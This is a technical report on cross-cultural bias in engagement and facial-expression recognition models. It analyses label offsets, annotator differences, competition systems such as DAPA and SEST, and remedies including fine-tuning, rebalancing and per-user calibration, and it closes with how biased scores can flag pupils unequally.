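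| SHAP weight | German network | French network | English network | Japanese network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluidity | 0.062 | 0.055 | 0.024 | 0.097 |
| Holding the speaking turn | 0.013 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| Silence | 0.011 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| Overall body movement | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.009 | 0.026 |
| Sideways tilt of the head (roll) | 0.008 | 0.008 | 0.007 | 0.026 |
| The expert's engagement | 0 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.010 |

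Some of these weights fit the correlations. The European networks made more use of who was speaking, which is more strongly correlated with the European labels. The Japanese network made much use of the expert's engagement, while the European networks gave it almost no weight. Funk and colleagues call this the Japanese network's most prominent input, but several others have larger weights, including fluidity, head roll and overall movement.

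Other weights don't match the correlations with engagement. Overall movement had its largest weight in the Japanese network, although it was almost unrelated to engagement in the Japanese sessions. Smiling had the strongest correlation of any facial movement Funk and colleagues report, but its weight stayed below 0.01 in every network. The networks received the left and right lip corners as separate inputs, which may have split the weight between them.

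Fluidity is the most puzzling feature because it had the largest weight in every network but almost no correlation with engagement in any language. Funk and colleagues suggest that the networks, which process 30 frames at a time, used patterns over time that a frame-by-frame correlation misses.

A curved relation would have the same effect. Suppose engaged people move either very smoothly, when they listen intently, or very jerkily, when they argue, while bored people fall in between. The correlation between fluidity and engagement would be close to zero, although fluidity would help to predict engagement.

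The networks may instead have learned something accidental. SHAP measures how much a model relies on an input, not whether it is right to do so. Fluidity is calculated from the body positions recorded by the Kinect camera, so jitter in the camera's readings can make a smooth movement look jerky. If the networks relied on such noise, differences between rooms and cameras could affect their predictions directly. Researchers could check this by retraining the networks without fluidity. If the accuracy hardly changed, the weight SHAP gave it would be weak evidence about how people show engagement.

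### How much could higher labels explain?

The Japanese sessions have noticeably higher engagement labels on average than the European ones. A simple calculation shows how much damage this could do. For any set of predictions,

$$\text{MSE} = (\text{average error})^2 + \text{variance of the errors}$$

A model that tracked every rise and fall perfectly but was always 0.2 too low would have an MSE of 0.2², or 0.04. The German network's MSE on Japanese speakers was 0.045, and the Japanese network's MSE on the three European groups was 0.044 to 0.046. A constant offset of 0.2 could therefore account for almost all of this error. This is an inference, since Funk and colleagues do not separate constant offset from errors in tracking.

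A fairer calculation allows for the error that a network makes even on its own group. The German network's disadvantage on Japanese speakers was 0.028, and an offset of 0.17, the square root of 0.028, would explain it. The table gives the same calculation for each pair of groups.

| European group | Offset needed to explain the European network's extra error on Japanese speakers | Offset needed to explain the Japanese network's extra error on the European group |
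|---|---|---|
| German | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| French | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| English | 0.09 | 0.16 |

If the only difference were that Japanese sessions got higher labels, the two numbers in each row would be about the same, because the gap between the averages is the same size in both directions. The numbers are nearly the same for German, but for French and English the Japanese network needs an offset almost twice as large, so something else must have added to its errors. It may have relied on the expert's engagement, which is a good clue in Japanese sessions but useless or slightly misleading in European ones.

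A change in how the labels relate to listening can also look like a constant offset. Japanese novices spent 87.5% of their time listening. German labels fall by about 0.15 during listening. If the German network therefore scored Japanese novices 0.15 too low whenever they listened, this would add 0.875 × 0.15², or about 0.020, to the MSE, which is about 70% of the network's extra error on Japanese speakers. But the English network should have made the same mistake, since the English-speaking novices' labels also fell by more than 0.15 during silence, and its extra error was only 0.009. The mechanism may therefore account for less than 70% of the German network's extra error.

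Results from the 2025 competition suggest that an offset does not explain the whole loss. Models trained on NoXi had an average concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) of 0.47 on NoXi and 0.07 on NoXi-J. If the labels and predictions both had a standard deviation of 0.13, an offset of 0.2 would only cut the CCC by about half, to a little over 0.2. Reaching 0.07 would take an offset of about 0.44, which is implausible on a scale from 0 to 1, so the models must also have had trouble following rises and falls in engagement.

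Most of those models had a conditional demographic disparity (CDD) close to zero for Japanese and Chinese speakers, but this doesn't rule out an offset. A weak model that gives everyone about the same score shows no disparity, even if its scores are 0.2 too low for one group.

### Labels that move in steps

The labels also change over time in different ways. In the plots in *Generalizable Engagement Estimation in Conversation via Domain Prompting and Parallel Attention*, the NoXi labels fluctuate constantly, while the Japanese and Chinese labels in NoXi-J stay at one level for a while and then jump to another.

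These steps probably come from how the annotators worked, for example from instructions to mark only clear changes, or from a different input device. Having few annotators could also cause such steps. When one annotator changes a score from 0.6 to 0.8, the score jumps by 0.2, but if four annotators make the same change at slightly different moments, their average rises in four steps of 0.05. However, by 2025 each NoXi-J session had at least three annotators, close to the NoXi average of 3.6.

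Labels that change in steps are harder to predict. If a listener's interest grows slowly over a minute but the annotator records the whole increase at once, a model that follows the listener's behaviour closely will not match the labels for most of that minute.

The number of annotators was a bigger problem in the 2024 cross-test. Funk and colleagues averaged three annotators' scores for every session except 37 of the Japanese ones, which had fewer. They put overall agreement at 0.63, using an index that appears to describe the reliability of an average over several annotators. Averaging $k$ annotators who each have reliability $r_1$ gives a reliability of

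$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

If 0.63 is the reliability of three annotators combined, a single annotator's reliability is about 0.36. Labels contain noise that no model can predict, so a model's correlation with them cannot exceed the square root of their reliability, which is 0.79 for three annotators and 0.60 for one.

These limits are rough. The winning 2025 entry scored a CCC of 0.795 on NoXi, which is at the limit for three annotators. Probably the labels there are more reliable than the overall figure implies, or the system has learned habits that the annotators share. Still, using one annotator instead of three could lower the best possible correlation by about a quarter, even without any cultural difference.

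### When annotators from two countries rate the same people

To find out whether annotators' backgrounds affect the labels, researchers need people from different cultures to rate the same recordings. In *The Importance of Socio-Cultural Differences for Annotating and Detecting the Affective States* (Okur, Alyuz and colleagues, 2019), five experts from the United States and five from Turkey labelled 14 hours of recordings of ten Turkish ninth-grade students using mathematics software. They marked each student as satisfied, bored or confused.

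The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It was 0.585 among the Turkish experts, 0.472 among the Americans and 0.379 across all ten. Among only the three most consistent experts from each country, it was 0.626 for the Turkish experts and 0.564 for the Americans, but still only 0.400 across the two countries. The Americans therefore agreed with one another reasonably well but judged differently from the Turkish experts, which noisier labelling alone would not explain.

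The labels also changed how well software seemed to work. Okur and colleagues trained separate detectors on each country's labels. During lessons, the camera-based detector had an F1 score of 0.77 with the Turkish labels and 0.65 with the American ones. For boredom, the scores were 0.86 and 0.67, and for satisfaction they were 0.41 and 0.62.

These scores don't prove that the Turkish labels were more accurate. It is easier for a detector to score well on a common state, and the results suggest that the Turkish experts saw boredom more often than the American experts did. If the overall score is an average weighted by how often each state occurred, about four-fifths of the Turkish labels for lessons must have been "bored", compared with roughly three-fifths of the American ones.

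Nobody rated American students, so the study can't show whether the Turkish experts were better at reading their own group or more consistent with everyone. They may also have understood what the students said, which would be a language advantage rather than a cultural one. But both panels rated the same behaviour by the same students, so the differences between their labels must come from the raters. An engagement dataset in which each country supplies its own annotators would also contain label differences that come from the raters.

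### Would Japanese annotators give higher scores?

According to the review *Emotion perception across cultures*, Americans consistently rate the same posed expressions as more intense than Japanese people do, for emotions including happiness, sadness and surprise, whatever the race or gender of the person in the photograph. *Interpreting the Intensity of Vocal Emotions Across Cultures* describes a study in which Americans gave such faces consistently higher ratings than Japanese participants did for every emotion except disgust. In *Cross-cultural emotion recognition and evaluation of Radboud faces database*, Dutch raters gave posed faces higher intensity scores than Indian raters did overall, but only surprise and anger differed clearly when the researchers tested each expression separately.

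If Japanese annotators scored the Japanese sessions and tended to give low engagement ratings, the labels there should have been lower than the European ones, but they were higher. Such a tendency therefore can't explain the gap, and may even have made it smaller.

However, in *Eye Contact Perception in the West and East*, Japanese participants saw more emotion in neutral faces than Finnish participants did. One explanation is that people used to restrained expressions assume a calm face may be hiding a feeling. Annotators who think this way would rate a quiet listener as more engaged, which fits the small drop in Japanese novices' labels during silence.

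A meta-analysis cited in *Interpreting the Intensity of Vocal Emotions Across Cultures* also found that people rate emotions as more intense when a member of their own group expresses them. This could raise the Japanese labels relative to the European ones only if European raters scored many sessions of Europeans from other groups, or if the effect were stronger in Japan. In all these studies, people rated how intense an emotion was, not how engaged someone was in a conversation.

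Having Japanese and European annotators each score sessions from both collections would resolve much of this question. If both groups still scored the Japanese sessions higher, the participants' behaviour would be the likely cause. If each group scored the two collections about equally, the gap would have come from the original annotators.

### When annotators see the same smile differently

Annotators can be biased even when they all come from the same culture. In *Understanding and Mitigating Annotation Bias in Facial Expression Recognition*, Yunliang Chen and Jungseock Joo tested whether people are more likely to label a woman "happy" than a man with the same smile. They used OpenFace to group photographs by their combination of AU6 (raised cheeks) and AU12 (raised lip corners), then compared the labels for men and women within each group.

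| Collection | Men labelled happy, with both movements present | Women labelled happy, with both movements present |
|---|---|---|
| AffectNet (manual labels) | 77.8% | 86.0% |
| RAF-DB | 80.8% | 90.5% |
| ExpW | 80.1% | 87.0% |
| Chicago Face Database | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| Karolinska faces | 83.8% | 77.1% |

In the three collections of internet photographs, women were clearly more likely to be labelled "happy", and men were more likely to be labelled "angry". In the two laboratory collections, where experts often check the pictures, the differences could be due to chance. Chen and Joo take this as a sign that trained experts are less biased. But the laboratory collections have only 980 and 1,207 photographs, while most of the others have tens of thousands. In the Chicago collection, among faces with raised lip corners but no raised cheeks, 48.7% of women and 38.3% of men were labelled "happy",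 and this ten-point gap was not statistically significant. A bias as large as the one in the internet collections could therefore go undetected in the laboratory ones.

A model can learn the bias from its training labels. Chen and Joo trained a network on ExpW and tested it on laboratory photographs in which 36.3% of both men and women were happy. It labelled 39.2% of the women and 33.4% of the men happy. They then changed some of the training labels at random, so that men and women with the same facial movements were equally likely to be labelled happy, and trained the network again. The gap fell from 5.7 percentage points to 0.5. They also balanced the number of men and women for each combination of movements in the second training set, so the new labels may not account for the whole reduction.

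Chen and Joo found no systematic racial bias in annotators' labels, but their test was weak because the people in the datasets are mostly young and white. It is still unclear whether labelling explains any of the racial gaps in emotion software.

This method is harder to apply to culture. Chen and Joo can call the difference a bias because they assume that the same smile means the same thing on a man's face and a woman's. Researchers could likewise compare Japanese and European listeners who smile, nod and speak equally often, and check whether their engagement labels match. But if silence is a more attentive behaviour in a Japanese conversation, the labels ought to differ, and forcing them to match would add an error. Researchers therefore need to know the culture to tell whether a difference between the labels is a mistake.

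### Four new languages that cost little

The engagement recordings help to separate the effect of language from other factors. The sessions in Arabic, Italian, Indonesian and Spanish come from the same European project as the English, French and German ones, and Müller and colleagues had them labelled by the same procedure as the NoXi training data. The Japanese and Chinese sessions were recorded at different sites, and their labels do not vary smoothly.

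The nine NoXi-trained models of 2025 averaged a CCC of 0.47 on NoXi, 0.35 on the four additional languages and 0.07 on NoXi-J. Their average fell about three times as much on the recordings from Japan as on the new languages recorded in Europe. The best competition entries lost almost nothing on the additional languages.

This suggests that a new language is not much of an obstacle in itself. If unfamiliar words or sounds were the main problem, a model trained on English, French and German should have failed on Indonesian, Arabic and Japanese alike. The results also count against a simple division between Europe and Asia, since a third of the additional sessions are in Indonesian.

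But these results can't show that culture doesn't matter. For the European sessions, the researchers recruited participants from local research facilities and their own social circles, so the Arabic and Indonesian speakers were probably living in Europe. They may have adapted to local habits of conversation or been unusually international to begin with. A model that works on Indonesian speakers in Europe might still fail on people in Jakarta.

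Some speakers in the additional-language sessions may not have been new to the models. The European recordings have 105 participants when counted by language, but only 87 different people took part, so some took part in more than one language. If a Spanish speaker also appeared in an English training session, the model had already been trained on that person's face and habits. With only 12 sessions in the additional languages, a few such cases could noticeably raise the score.

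The comparison also cannot separate the effect of culture from that of recording and labelling, because the Japanese sessions also differed in room, audio equipment, recruitment and probably annotators. The Chinese sessions offer a partial check, because they were recorded in the same laboratory as the Japanese ones but in a different language. The NoXi-trained video model underrated both groups by almost the same amount, although one group smiled the most and the other the least. This hints at a shared cause, such as the room or the way annotators scored the sessions. But the Chinese participants were living in Japan and may have picked up Japanese habits, and other models' errors differed more between the two groups. To separate the causes, researchers would have to record Japanese speakers at one of the European sites and Europeans in the Japanese laboratory, and have the same annotators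 score them all.

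## What narrows the gap, and at what cost?

The most direct remedy is *fine-tuning*, which means training an existing model further on recordings from the new group. Funk and colleagues fine-tuned the networks from their 2024 cross-test. They had originally trained each network with five passes through its sessions. They fine-tuned it with one pass through another language group's sessions, at a quarter of the original learning rate (the size of each change to the network's weights).

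| Network trained on | Tested on | MSE before fine-tuning | MSE after | MSE of a network trained only on the tested group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese | German | 0.044 | 0.011 | 0.008 |
| Japanese | French | 0.046 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| Japanese | English | 0.046 | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| German | Japanese | 0.045 | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| French | Japanese | 0.027 | 0.016 | 0.017 |
| English | Japanese | 0.026 | 0.015 | 0.017 |

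The Japanese network's mean squared error on the European groups fell from about 0.045 to between 0.011 and 0.021. This closed more than 90% of the gap in error between it and networks trained on those groups from the start.

The European networks needed few Japanese recordings to match the Japanese network on Japanese speakers. Funk and colleagues left out the 37 Japanese sessions with fewer than three annotators, so at most 11 sessions, or under three hours of conversation, remained for fine-tuning. The fine-tuned networks were slightly more accurate on Japanese speakers than the Japanese network. That network had also trained on the 37 sessions with fewer annotators, so noisier labels may explain its lower accuracy. The difference is also very small for a test on four sessions.

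One short pass of fine-tuning may have been enough because much of the original error was probably a constant offset caused by the higher Japanese labels. A network can correct such an offset by changing the constant it adds to its output. A developer could test this by subtracting a fixed amount from the Japanese network's scores for Europeans. If that worked as well as fine-tuning, a new group would need only enough labels to estimate its average. Funk and colleagues did not report such a test.

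Their text also describes testing the fine-tuned networks on "the respective training set", while the tables refer to test sets. This is probably a slip, but if the text is right, the reported errors after fine-tuning are too low.

Most of the work is labelling. If three annotators each watch both participants in 11 sessions once at normal speed, they need about 16 hours. Fine-tuning can also make a model worse on the people it was first trained on, a problem called *catastrophic forgetting*. Funk and colleagues report each fine-tuned network's error only on the new group, so their results don't show whether this happened. The effect can be mild, since the Kuwaiti classroom system lost only about two percentage points on general images after its local training.

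### One model for everyone

A developer can avoid forgetting by training one model on all the groups at once. Funk and colleagues' pooled network had an MSE of 0.014 on Japanese speakers, the lowest of any network they trained. But it was less accurate on each European group than the network trained only on Europeans.

| Tested on | Network trained on Europeans | Network trained on all four groups | Share of all labelled frames |
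|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.008 | 0.011 | 17% |
| French | 0.015 | 0.019 | 22% |
| English | 0.020 | 0.022 | 26% |
| Japanese | 0.033 | 0.014 | 35% |

The error rose by 38% for German speakers, 27% for French speakers and 10% for English speakers, so it rose more for the groups with fewer frames. Three groups are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the hand-energy example, in which one shared weight was a compromise that favoured the larger group.

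The researchers then fine-tuned the pooled network on the Japanese sessions, and its error there rose from 0.014 to 0.017, which they call surprising. The extra training used only the few sessions with three annotators, so it may have fitted the network to the habits of a few people. The rise could also be due to chance, since an increase of 0.012 on one of the four test sessions would produce it.

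### A vector for each dataset

*Domain prompting* aims to train one model on all the data without forcing the same compromise on every group. *Generalizable Engagement Estimation in Conversation via Domain Prompting and Parallel Attention* used it in DAPA, the system that won the 2025 MultiMediate competition. Each dataset gets its own *prompt*, a list of numbers that starts out random. The software attaches the prompt to both speakers' measurements, and training adjusts it along with the rest of the network.

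A simplified model shows what the prompt can do. Suppose the system predicted engagement as

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot x + v \cdot p_d$$

where $x$ is a person's behaviour, $p_d$ is the prompt for dataset $d$, and $w$ and $v$ are learned weights. The second term does not depend on behaviour, so the prompt could only raise or lower the scores for a dataset. A neural network can go further and, for example, give nods less weight when the NoXi-J prompt is present.

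When the researchers removed the prompts, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC) fell from 0.705 to 0.669 on the NoXi-J validation sessions, which developers use to choose between versions of a model. On NoXi it fell from 0.837 to 0.822.

DAPA's other addition links each speaker's behaviour to the partner's. Without prompts, it added 0.015 on NoXi-J and 0.014 on NoXi. One might have expected a larger gain on NoXi-J, because Japanese experts' and novices' engagement rises and falls together.

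The gain from the prompts is small compared with the paper's headline improvement of 0.45 on the NoXi-J test sessions. That improvement is over the organisers' simple voice model, which was trained only on European recordings, so much of it comes from having Japanese and Chinese data at all. The complete system also scored 0.722 on the NoXi-J validation sessions but only 0.58 on the test sessions, a drop four times as large as the gain from the prompts. Training used one fixed random seed (the starting point for its random choices), so the results do not show how much the gain would vary between runs.

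The prompts mark datasets rather than cultures, since Japanese and Chinese sessions share one prompt and English, French and German sessions share another. The NoXi-J labels move in steps while the NoXi labels fluctuate constantly, so a prompt could improve predictions just by encoding how annotators in one project worked. To separate cultural differences from annotation differences, researchers could give Japanese and Chinese speakers different prompts, or have one team relabel both collections. The method also has no prompt for a new dataset, and the paper acknowledges that adapting to one requires retraining.

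### The 2026 entries

The same research group won in 2026 with SEST, a system described in *Semantic-Enhanced Sparse Temporal Modeling for Dynamic Engagement Estimation in Multimodal Interactions*. It uses Gemini Embedding 2, a multimodal language model from Google that turns video, sound and text into a list of 3,072 numbers. For each stretch of conversation, the researchers gave the model one speaker's picture and voice together with the dialogue, then did the same for the partner. They did not train the model further. A smaller network combined the two lists with conventional measurements of face, body and voice.

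SEST also processes only every third frame, or every fourth on NoXi-J, so it can cover 11.5 seconds of conversation at a time with less computation. The table gives validation CCC for different versions.

| Version | NoXi | NoXi-J |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional measurements, every frame | 0.840 | 0.693 |
| With language model numbers | 0.845 | 0.706 |
| With skipped frames | 0.853 | 0.726 |
| With both | 0.864 | 0.738 |
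| With both, but language model numbers added at the start | 0.854 | 0.674 |
| Language model numbers only | 0.649 | 0.551 |

Skipping frames accounts for most of the improvement on NoXi-J. It gives the model a longer view, which should suit the step-like labels there, so part of this gain may again reflect the annotators' procedure. The language model helped less than one might expect of a system trained on many languages. Adding its output before the part of the network that works over time lowered the score on NoXi-J from 0.726 to 0.674 and hardly changed the score on NoXi.

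DAPA and SEST both improved results on NoXi and NoXi-J but closed little of the gap between the two collections. On the validation sessions, the difference in CCC shrank from 0.153 to 0.133 with DAPA's additions and from 0.147 to 0.126 with SEST's.

SEST's accuracy depends on sending people's conversations to an outside company's language model. For privacy reasons, the organisers had not released videos of the children in the competition's new play recordings, so the winning team could not use the language model for those recordings. SEST also averages the predictions of five separately trained models, which multiplies the computing. Both DAPA and SEST use frames that come after the moment they score, so a robot tutor would have to wait before using their estimates.

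Funk and colleagues describe several other approaches in their report on the 2026 competition. The team NUDT_LDM-AF, which did best on NoXi and on the additional languages, used "learnable domain memories", another way of storing what is specific to each dataset. USTC_IAT_United extended DAPA to conversations with several people and did best on the German group discussions, for which entrants had only six labelled sessions. On NoXi-J, which has Japanese and Chinese speakers, mltac did best with temporal convolutional networks, which slide small filters along the recording to detect patterns over time. Its system relied on modelling time and interaction, and the organisers mention no special treatment of culture in it.

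### Adjusting the model to a face's apparent group

Other researchers have tried to build cultural differences into emotion software directly. For *Beyond Universality*, Singh, Dandapat and colleagues (2026) collected GCC-FER, a set of 23,934 five-second clips of people from four groups, which they call African, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian. Annotators assigned each clip one of seven expressions.

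The researchers measured 20 action units in each clip and averaged them within each group. Each average profile became the starting point for a list of 128 numbers that training then adjusted. From this list the system calculates a scale $a_c$ and a shift $b_c$ for group $c$, and applies them to the 768 numbers $f$ with which a video network describes the face:

$$f' = a_c \odot f + b_c$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each number in $f$ is multiplied by its own factor. For example, if cheek raises were usually weaker in one group, the system could amplify the numbers that represent them.

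The table compares this system with simpler versions. Average recall is the share of clips of each expression that the system got right, averaged over the seven expressions. Accuracy is the share of all clips it got right.

| Version | Average recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No group information | 54.2% | 58.1% |
| Scale and shift per group, random starting numbers | 57.0% | 61.2% |
| Group label attached to the description of the face | 59.0% | 63.5% |
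| Separate final classifier for each group | 59.4% | 64.2% |
| Fixed action-unit profile | 59.5% | 63.8% |
| Action-unit profile adjusted in training | 61.7% | 64.8% |

The full system's average recall was 7.5 points higher than that of the version without group information. Adding only a group label raised recall by 4.8 points, so the action-unit profiles added at most another 2.7 points.

The first weakness is that the groups come from different kinds of video. Singh and colleagues took the African and South Asian clips from YouTube and the Caucasian and East Asian ones from DFEW, an existing collection of film clips. A group label therefore also gives the system information about lighting, camera work, acting and the annotation team.

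A system given the label can also learn which expressions to expect. Neutral faces make up 35% of the South Asian clips and 28% of the African ones, but only 17% of the Caucasian and 14% of the East Asian ones. The South Asian group has nearly eight neutral clips for every frightened one, while the Caucasian group has fewer than two. If a face could equally well be neutral or afraid, a system with the label would tend to choose "neutral" more often for a South Asian person. It would then score higher on this collection but miss more frightened South Asian people outside it. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues used deliberately biased datasets and found that models readily learn such skews. Singh and colleagues gave hard clips more weight in training, which may have reduced the effect.

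The second weakness is that the researchers assigned "culture" by how people looked, not where they grew up. Two annotators sorted the people in the clips into the four groups, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the DeepFace program provided a third classification. The researchers kept a clip if at least two of the three agreed. As a check, they trained a network to tell the groups apart, and it was right 88% of the time. They take this as confirmation that the cultural grouping is consistent, but the network could have used skin colour or picture quality.

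A further test raises doubts about the cause of the gains. On DFEW, the researchers gave every clip the same scale and shift, based on the average profile of all the groups. Average recall rose from 53.1% to 58.9%, and they conclude that a general profile helps even when nobody knows a person's culture. But the next layer of the network multiplies the description by its own weights $W$ and adds its own constants, and

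$$W(a \odot f + b) = W'f + b'$$

where $W'$ is $W$ with its columns rescaled by $a$, and $b' = Wb$. The layer could have learned $W'$ and $b'$ without any profile, so the same adjustment for everyone gives the network no new ability. The gain of 5.8 points must come from something else, such as a more favourable course of training, and this could also explain part of the gain from group-specific profiles.

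The paper's main result on DFEW, an average recall of 63.9% with group-specific profiles, also fits poorly with its more detailed figures. The recall rates for the seven expressions average only 53.5%, about the same as without any cultural adjustment. These rates seem to come from one of the five rounds of testing, in which case the other four would have to average about 66.5%.

The paper also does not show whether the system narrows the gaps between groups. Its only results by group come from four models, each trained on one group, with average recall ranging from 58.3% for South Asian clips to 63.1% for Caucasian ones. A system could gain 7.5 points overall by improving on the groups it already recognized best. To show a reduction in bias, the researchers would have to report each group's accuracy with and without the adjustment.

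### Rebalancing the training data

Another common remedy is to give underrepresented people more influence in training. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) did this for age, using the weight

$$w_{s,a} = \frac{N_{\min}}{N_{s,a}}$$

where $N_{s,a}$ is the number of photographs with expression $s$ and age group $a$, and $N_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest such group. Suppose a collection has 10,000 photographs of happy young adults and 100 of frightened old people, and the latter is the smallest group. Each happy photograph gets a weight of 0.01 and each frightened one a weight of 1, so both groups count as 100 photographs.

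This weighting corrects both a shortage of old people and a skewed mix of expressions among them, but it doesn't add any new faces. The network still learns what fear looks like in old age from only 100 pictures. Because each of these counts a hundred times as much as a happy one, the network may memorise their accidental details.

*Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation* tested methods for reducing disparities between groups in models that estimate gaze direction. Resampling (changing how often the model trains on each group's images) and reweighting reduced disparities more often than the other methods, but the results varied. On one dataset, the PureGaze model consistently benefited from resampling by both ethnicity and gender, while another model became less accurate and less fair in some comparisons when it trained more often on the smaller ethnic groups'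 images.

More evidence comes from software that guesses a person's gender, which is an easier task than reading emotion. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025) found that a model trained on a balanced collection recognised Black and Southeast Asian women more consistently, but was slightly less accurate overall than models trained on two existing collections. In *Fairness Without Labels* (2025), a model guessed the gender of people in unlabelled photographs, and the researchers balanced the photographs by guessed gender before using them for further training. The gender gap shrank by 44% and accuracy rose by 6.5% to 79.8%. This method needs much less labelling, but a model that misjudges some group would balance that group incorrectly.

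Balanced training sets do not necessarily reduce bias more than skewed ones, according to earlier work cited in *DenseFace* (2026), a paper on recognising people's identity. The paper also notes that collecting balanced, labelled pictures is slow and difficult. Equal numbers of photographs do not correct differences in lighting or annotators' bias.

### Making fairness part of the training goal

A *fairness constraint* penalises a model during training for treating groups differently. For an engagement model, the quantity to minimise could be

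$$\text{loss} = (1 - \text{CCC}) + \lambda \, |\text{CDD}|$$

where CDD is the conditional demographic disparity and the developer chooses $\lambda$ to set how much fairness counts. DAPA and SEST were trained on the first term alone for continuous engagement scores, so nothing in their training directly discouraged differences between groups.

The best direct comparison in these sources between reweighting and a constraint based on equalized odds comes from medicine. *Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (2026) tested both on networks that turn raw scanner data into pictures. The constraint reduced disparities slightly more than reweighting did, but its largest median improvement, for differences between the sexes, was only 16.5%. Both methods reduced performance a little, reweighting less than the constraint.

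For engagement, a constraint has two additional problems. CDD treats the labels as correct, so the penalty would teach the model to reproduce any bias the annotators shared. The model also can't treat groups differently unless its inputs reveal who belongs to which. Suppose it scores group A correctly and group B 0.2 too low, and it can't tell them apart. The best it can do is raise everyone's score by 0.1. The overall MSE falls from 0.02 to 0.01, but group A's scores are now too high and the gap between the groups' errors is still 0.2. A larger $\lambda$ would help only by pushing the model towards giving everyone similar scores.

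### Calibrating to one person

A system can also adapt to each user. Rudovic and colleagues found that a small amount of data from an autistic child made engagement estimates for that child more accurate. *An Intelligent Decision Support System for Emotion Monitoring using Microscopic Fixational Dynamics* (2026) measured how much data this kind of calibration needs. Its system, EmoGaze, estimates emotion from the tiny movements that eyes make while a person looks at one spot. Its F1 score for a new user was 75.5%. Adding 1% of the user's data, with extra weight in training, improved the score by 2.3%. Adding 20% raised it to 84.2%, with little gain beyond the first 10%. The researchers estimated that calibration takes the user less than a minute.

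The user still has to supply labels by saying what they feel. *Personalized Feature Translation for Expression Recognition* (2025) avoids this by using only pictures of the user's neutral face. The system first learns to convert the description of one person's face into that of another while keeping the expression. It then adjusts a few layers of this converter to the new user. This could help people whose resting face software classifies as slightly angry, since the system has a record of their neutral face.

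Other systems adapt while they run, without labels or changes to the main model. They store the frames of a person that the model classified most confidently and compare new frames with them. *Test-Time Adaptation with Online Personalized Energy-Based Cache for Fine-Grained Video Expression Recognition* (2026) tested this on ten people from BioVid, a collection of recordings of people exposed to painful heat. The method was right 81.0% of the time, against 76.1% for the best competing method, and was best or tied for best on all ten people. The improvement was smaller on a harder collection. *Test-Time Adaptation via Cache Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition in Videos* (2026) found that storing frames this way takes less time and memory than adjusting prompts for each person. However, if the model is confidently wrong about someone, the stored frames will tend to reinforce the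 mistake.

Personal calibration has an advantage over group adjustments because nobody has to decide which culture a user belongs to. Measuring each listener against their own average also removes any steady difference in how often people nod. SEST similarly rescales its measurements within each session.

Software that scores departures from a person's average will find nothing unusual about a pupil who is bored for a whole lesson, because the average includes the boredom. Calibrating with a neutral photograph doesn't show whether silence means attention or boredom for that person either. Calibration therefore works better for differences in how strongly people move than for differences in what their movements mean. It also requires the software to keep a record of each user's face or behaviour.

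### Should users state their culture, or should software estimate it?

Domain prompts, group profiles and separately fine-tuned models all require assigning each user to a group. A developer could ask users which group they belong to, infer it from their language, or use software to predict it from their faces.

Guessing users' groups from their faces requires no effort from them, but it estimates apparent ancestry rather than culture. A woman of Japanese descent who grew up in Toronto would get the adjustment meant for people in East Asia, and she would probably never find out. People who have moved between countries or whose parents come from different countries are the most likely to get the wrong adjustment. Singh and colleagues do not report testing their system with wrong group labels, so the size of the harm is unknown.

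Language is a better clue to conversational habits because the listener is using it during the conversation. But one language group can include several cultures, as the English sessions in NoXi+J do. Funk and colleagues suggest that dividing participants by home culture could help.

Adjusting scores by group can make them less accurate for many people, even when the group labels are correct. Suppose a model scores the members of a group 0.1 too low on average, and the error varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding 0.1 to everyone's score halves the mean squared error, from 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 to 0.1² = 0.01. But because this treats everyone as a typical member of the group, it makes the score less accurate for anyone who needed a correction of less than 0.05, which is 31% of the group if the errors are normally distributed.

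The adjustment can also be a stereotype with no basis in how people behave. This happened when vision-language models rated pictures from the perspective of an older adult, and it could happen with a model told only "Japanese". Fine-tuning on recordings of Japanese speakers at least bases the adjustment on observed behaviour, although the labels may still contain the annotators' stereotypes.

Asking users about their cultural identity gives them some control, provided they can decline and still get a usable score. The answer may not produce a reliable adjustment, because a person may identify with a culture without sharing its habits of nodding or smiling. Funk and colleagues asked the NoXi+J participants to describe their cultural identity and recorded the language of each session. Researchers could therefore test whether stated identity improves predictions more than language does, and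 whether either works better than measuring how the person usually behaves.

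## Who is harmed, and would equal accuracy be enough?

A biased score does harm when somebody acts on it, often by comparing it with a cut-off. Suppose a school's software alerts the teacher whenever a pupil's engagement score falls below 0.5, and it scores one group of pupils 0.12 too low. That is about how far the video model trained on European recordings underrated Chinese speakers in 2025. If annotators would rate a pupil in this group at 0.6, the software gives her 0.48 and reports her as disengaged. A classmate from another group who is just as engaged gets 0.6 and no alert.

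### How a small error becomes a large difference

The same thing happens to every pupil in the group whose engagement is between 0.5 and 0.62. If engagement in every group follows a bell curve with an average of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.13, that is about a fifth of the group. The table gives the share of pupils the software would report at three cut-offs.

| Cut-off | Group scored accurately | Group scored 0.12 too low | Group scored 0.12 too high |
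|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6.2% | 26.9% | 0.7% |
| 0.4 | 1.1% | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| 0.3 | 0.1% | 1.6% | almost none |

All three groups are equally engaged, but at a cut-off of 0.5 the software flags the underrated pupils four times as often as the accurately scored ones. Lowering the cut-off to 0.3 spares most pupils an alert, but the ratio rises to about 15 because a small shift in scores has a larger proportional effect in the tail of a bell curve.

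The last two columns show why equal accuracy is not enough. Errors of equal size in opposite directions give both groups the same mean squared error (MSE), 0.0144, and the same concordance correlation coefficient (CCC). A vendor could therefore correctly claim equal accuracy for two groups even though its software reports pupils in one group as disengaged nearly 40 times as often as pupils in the other. The overrated group is also harmed, because the software misses about nine in ten of its disengaged pupils, who may need help.

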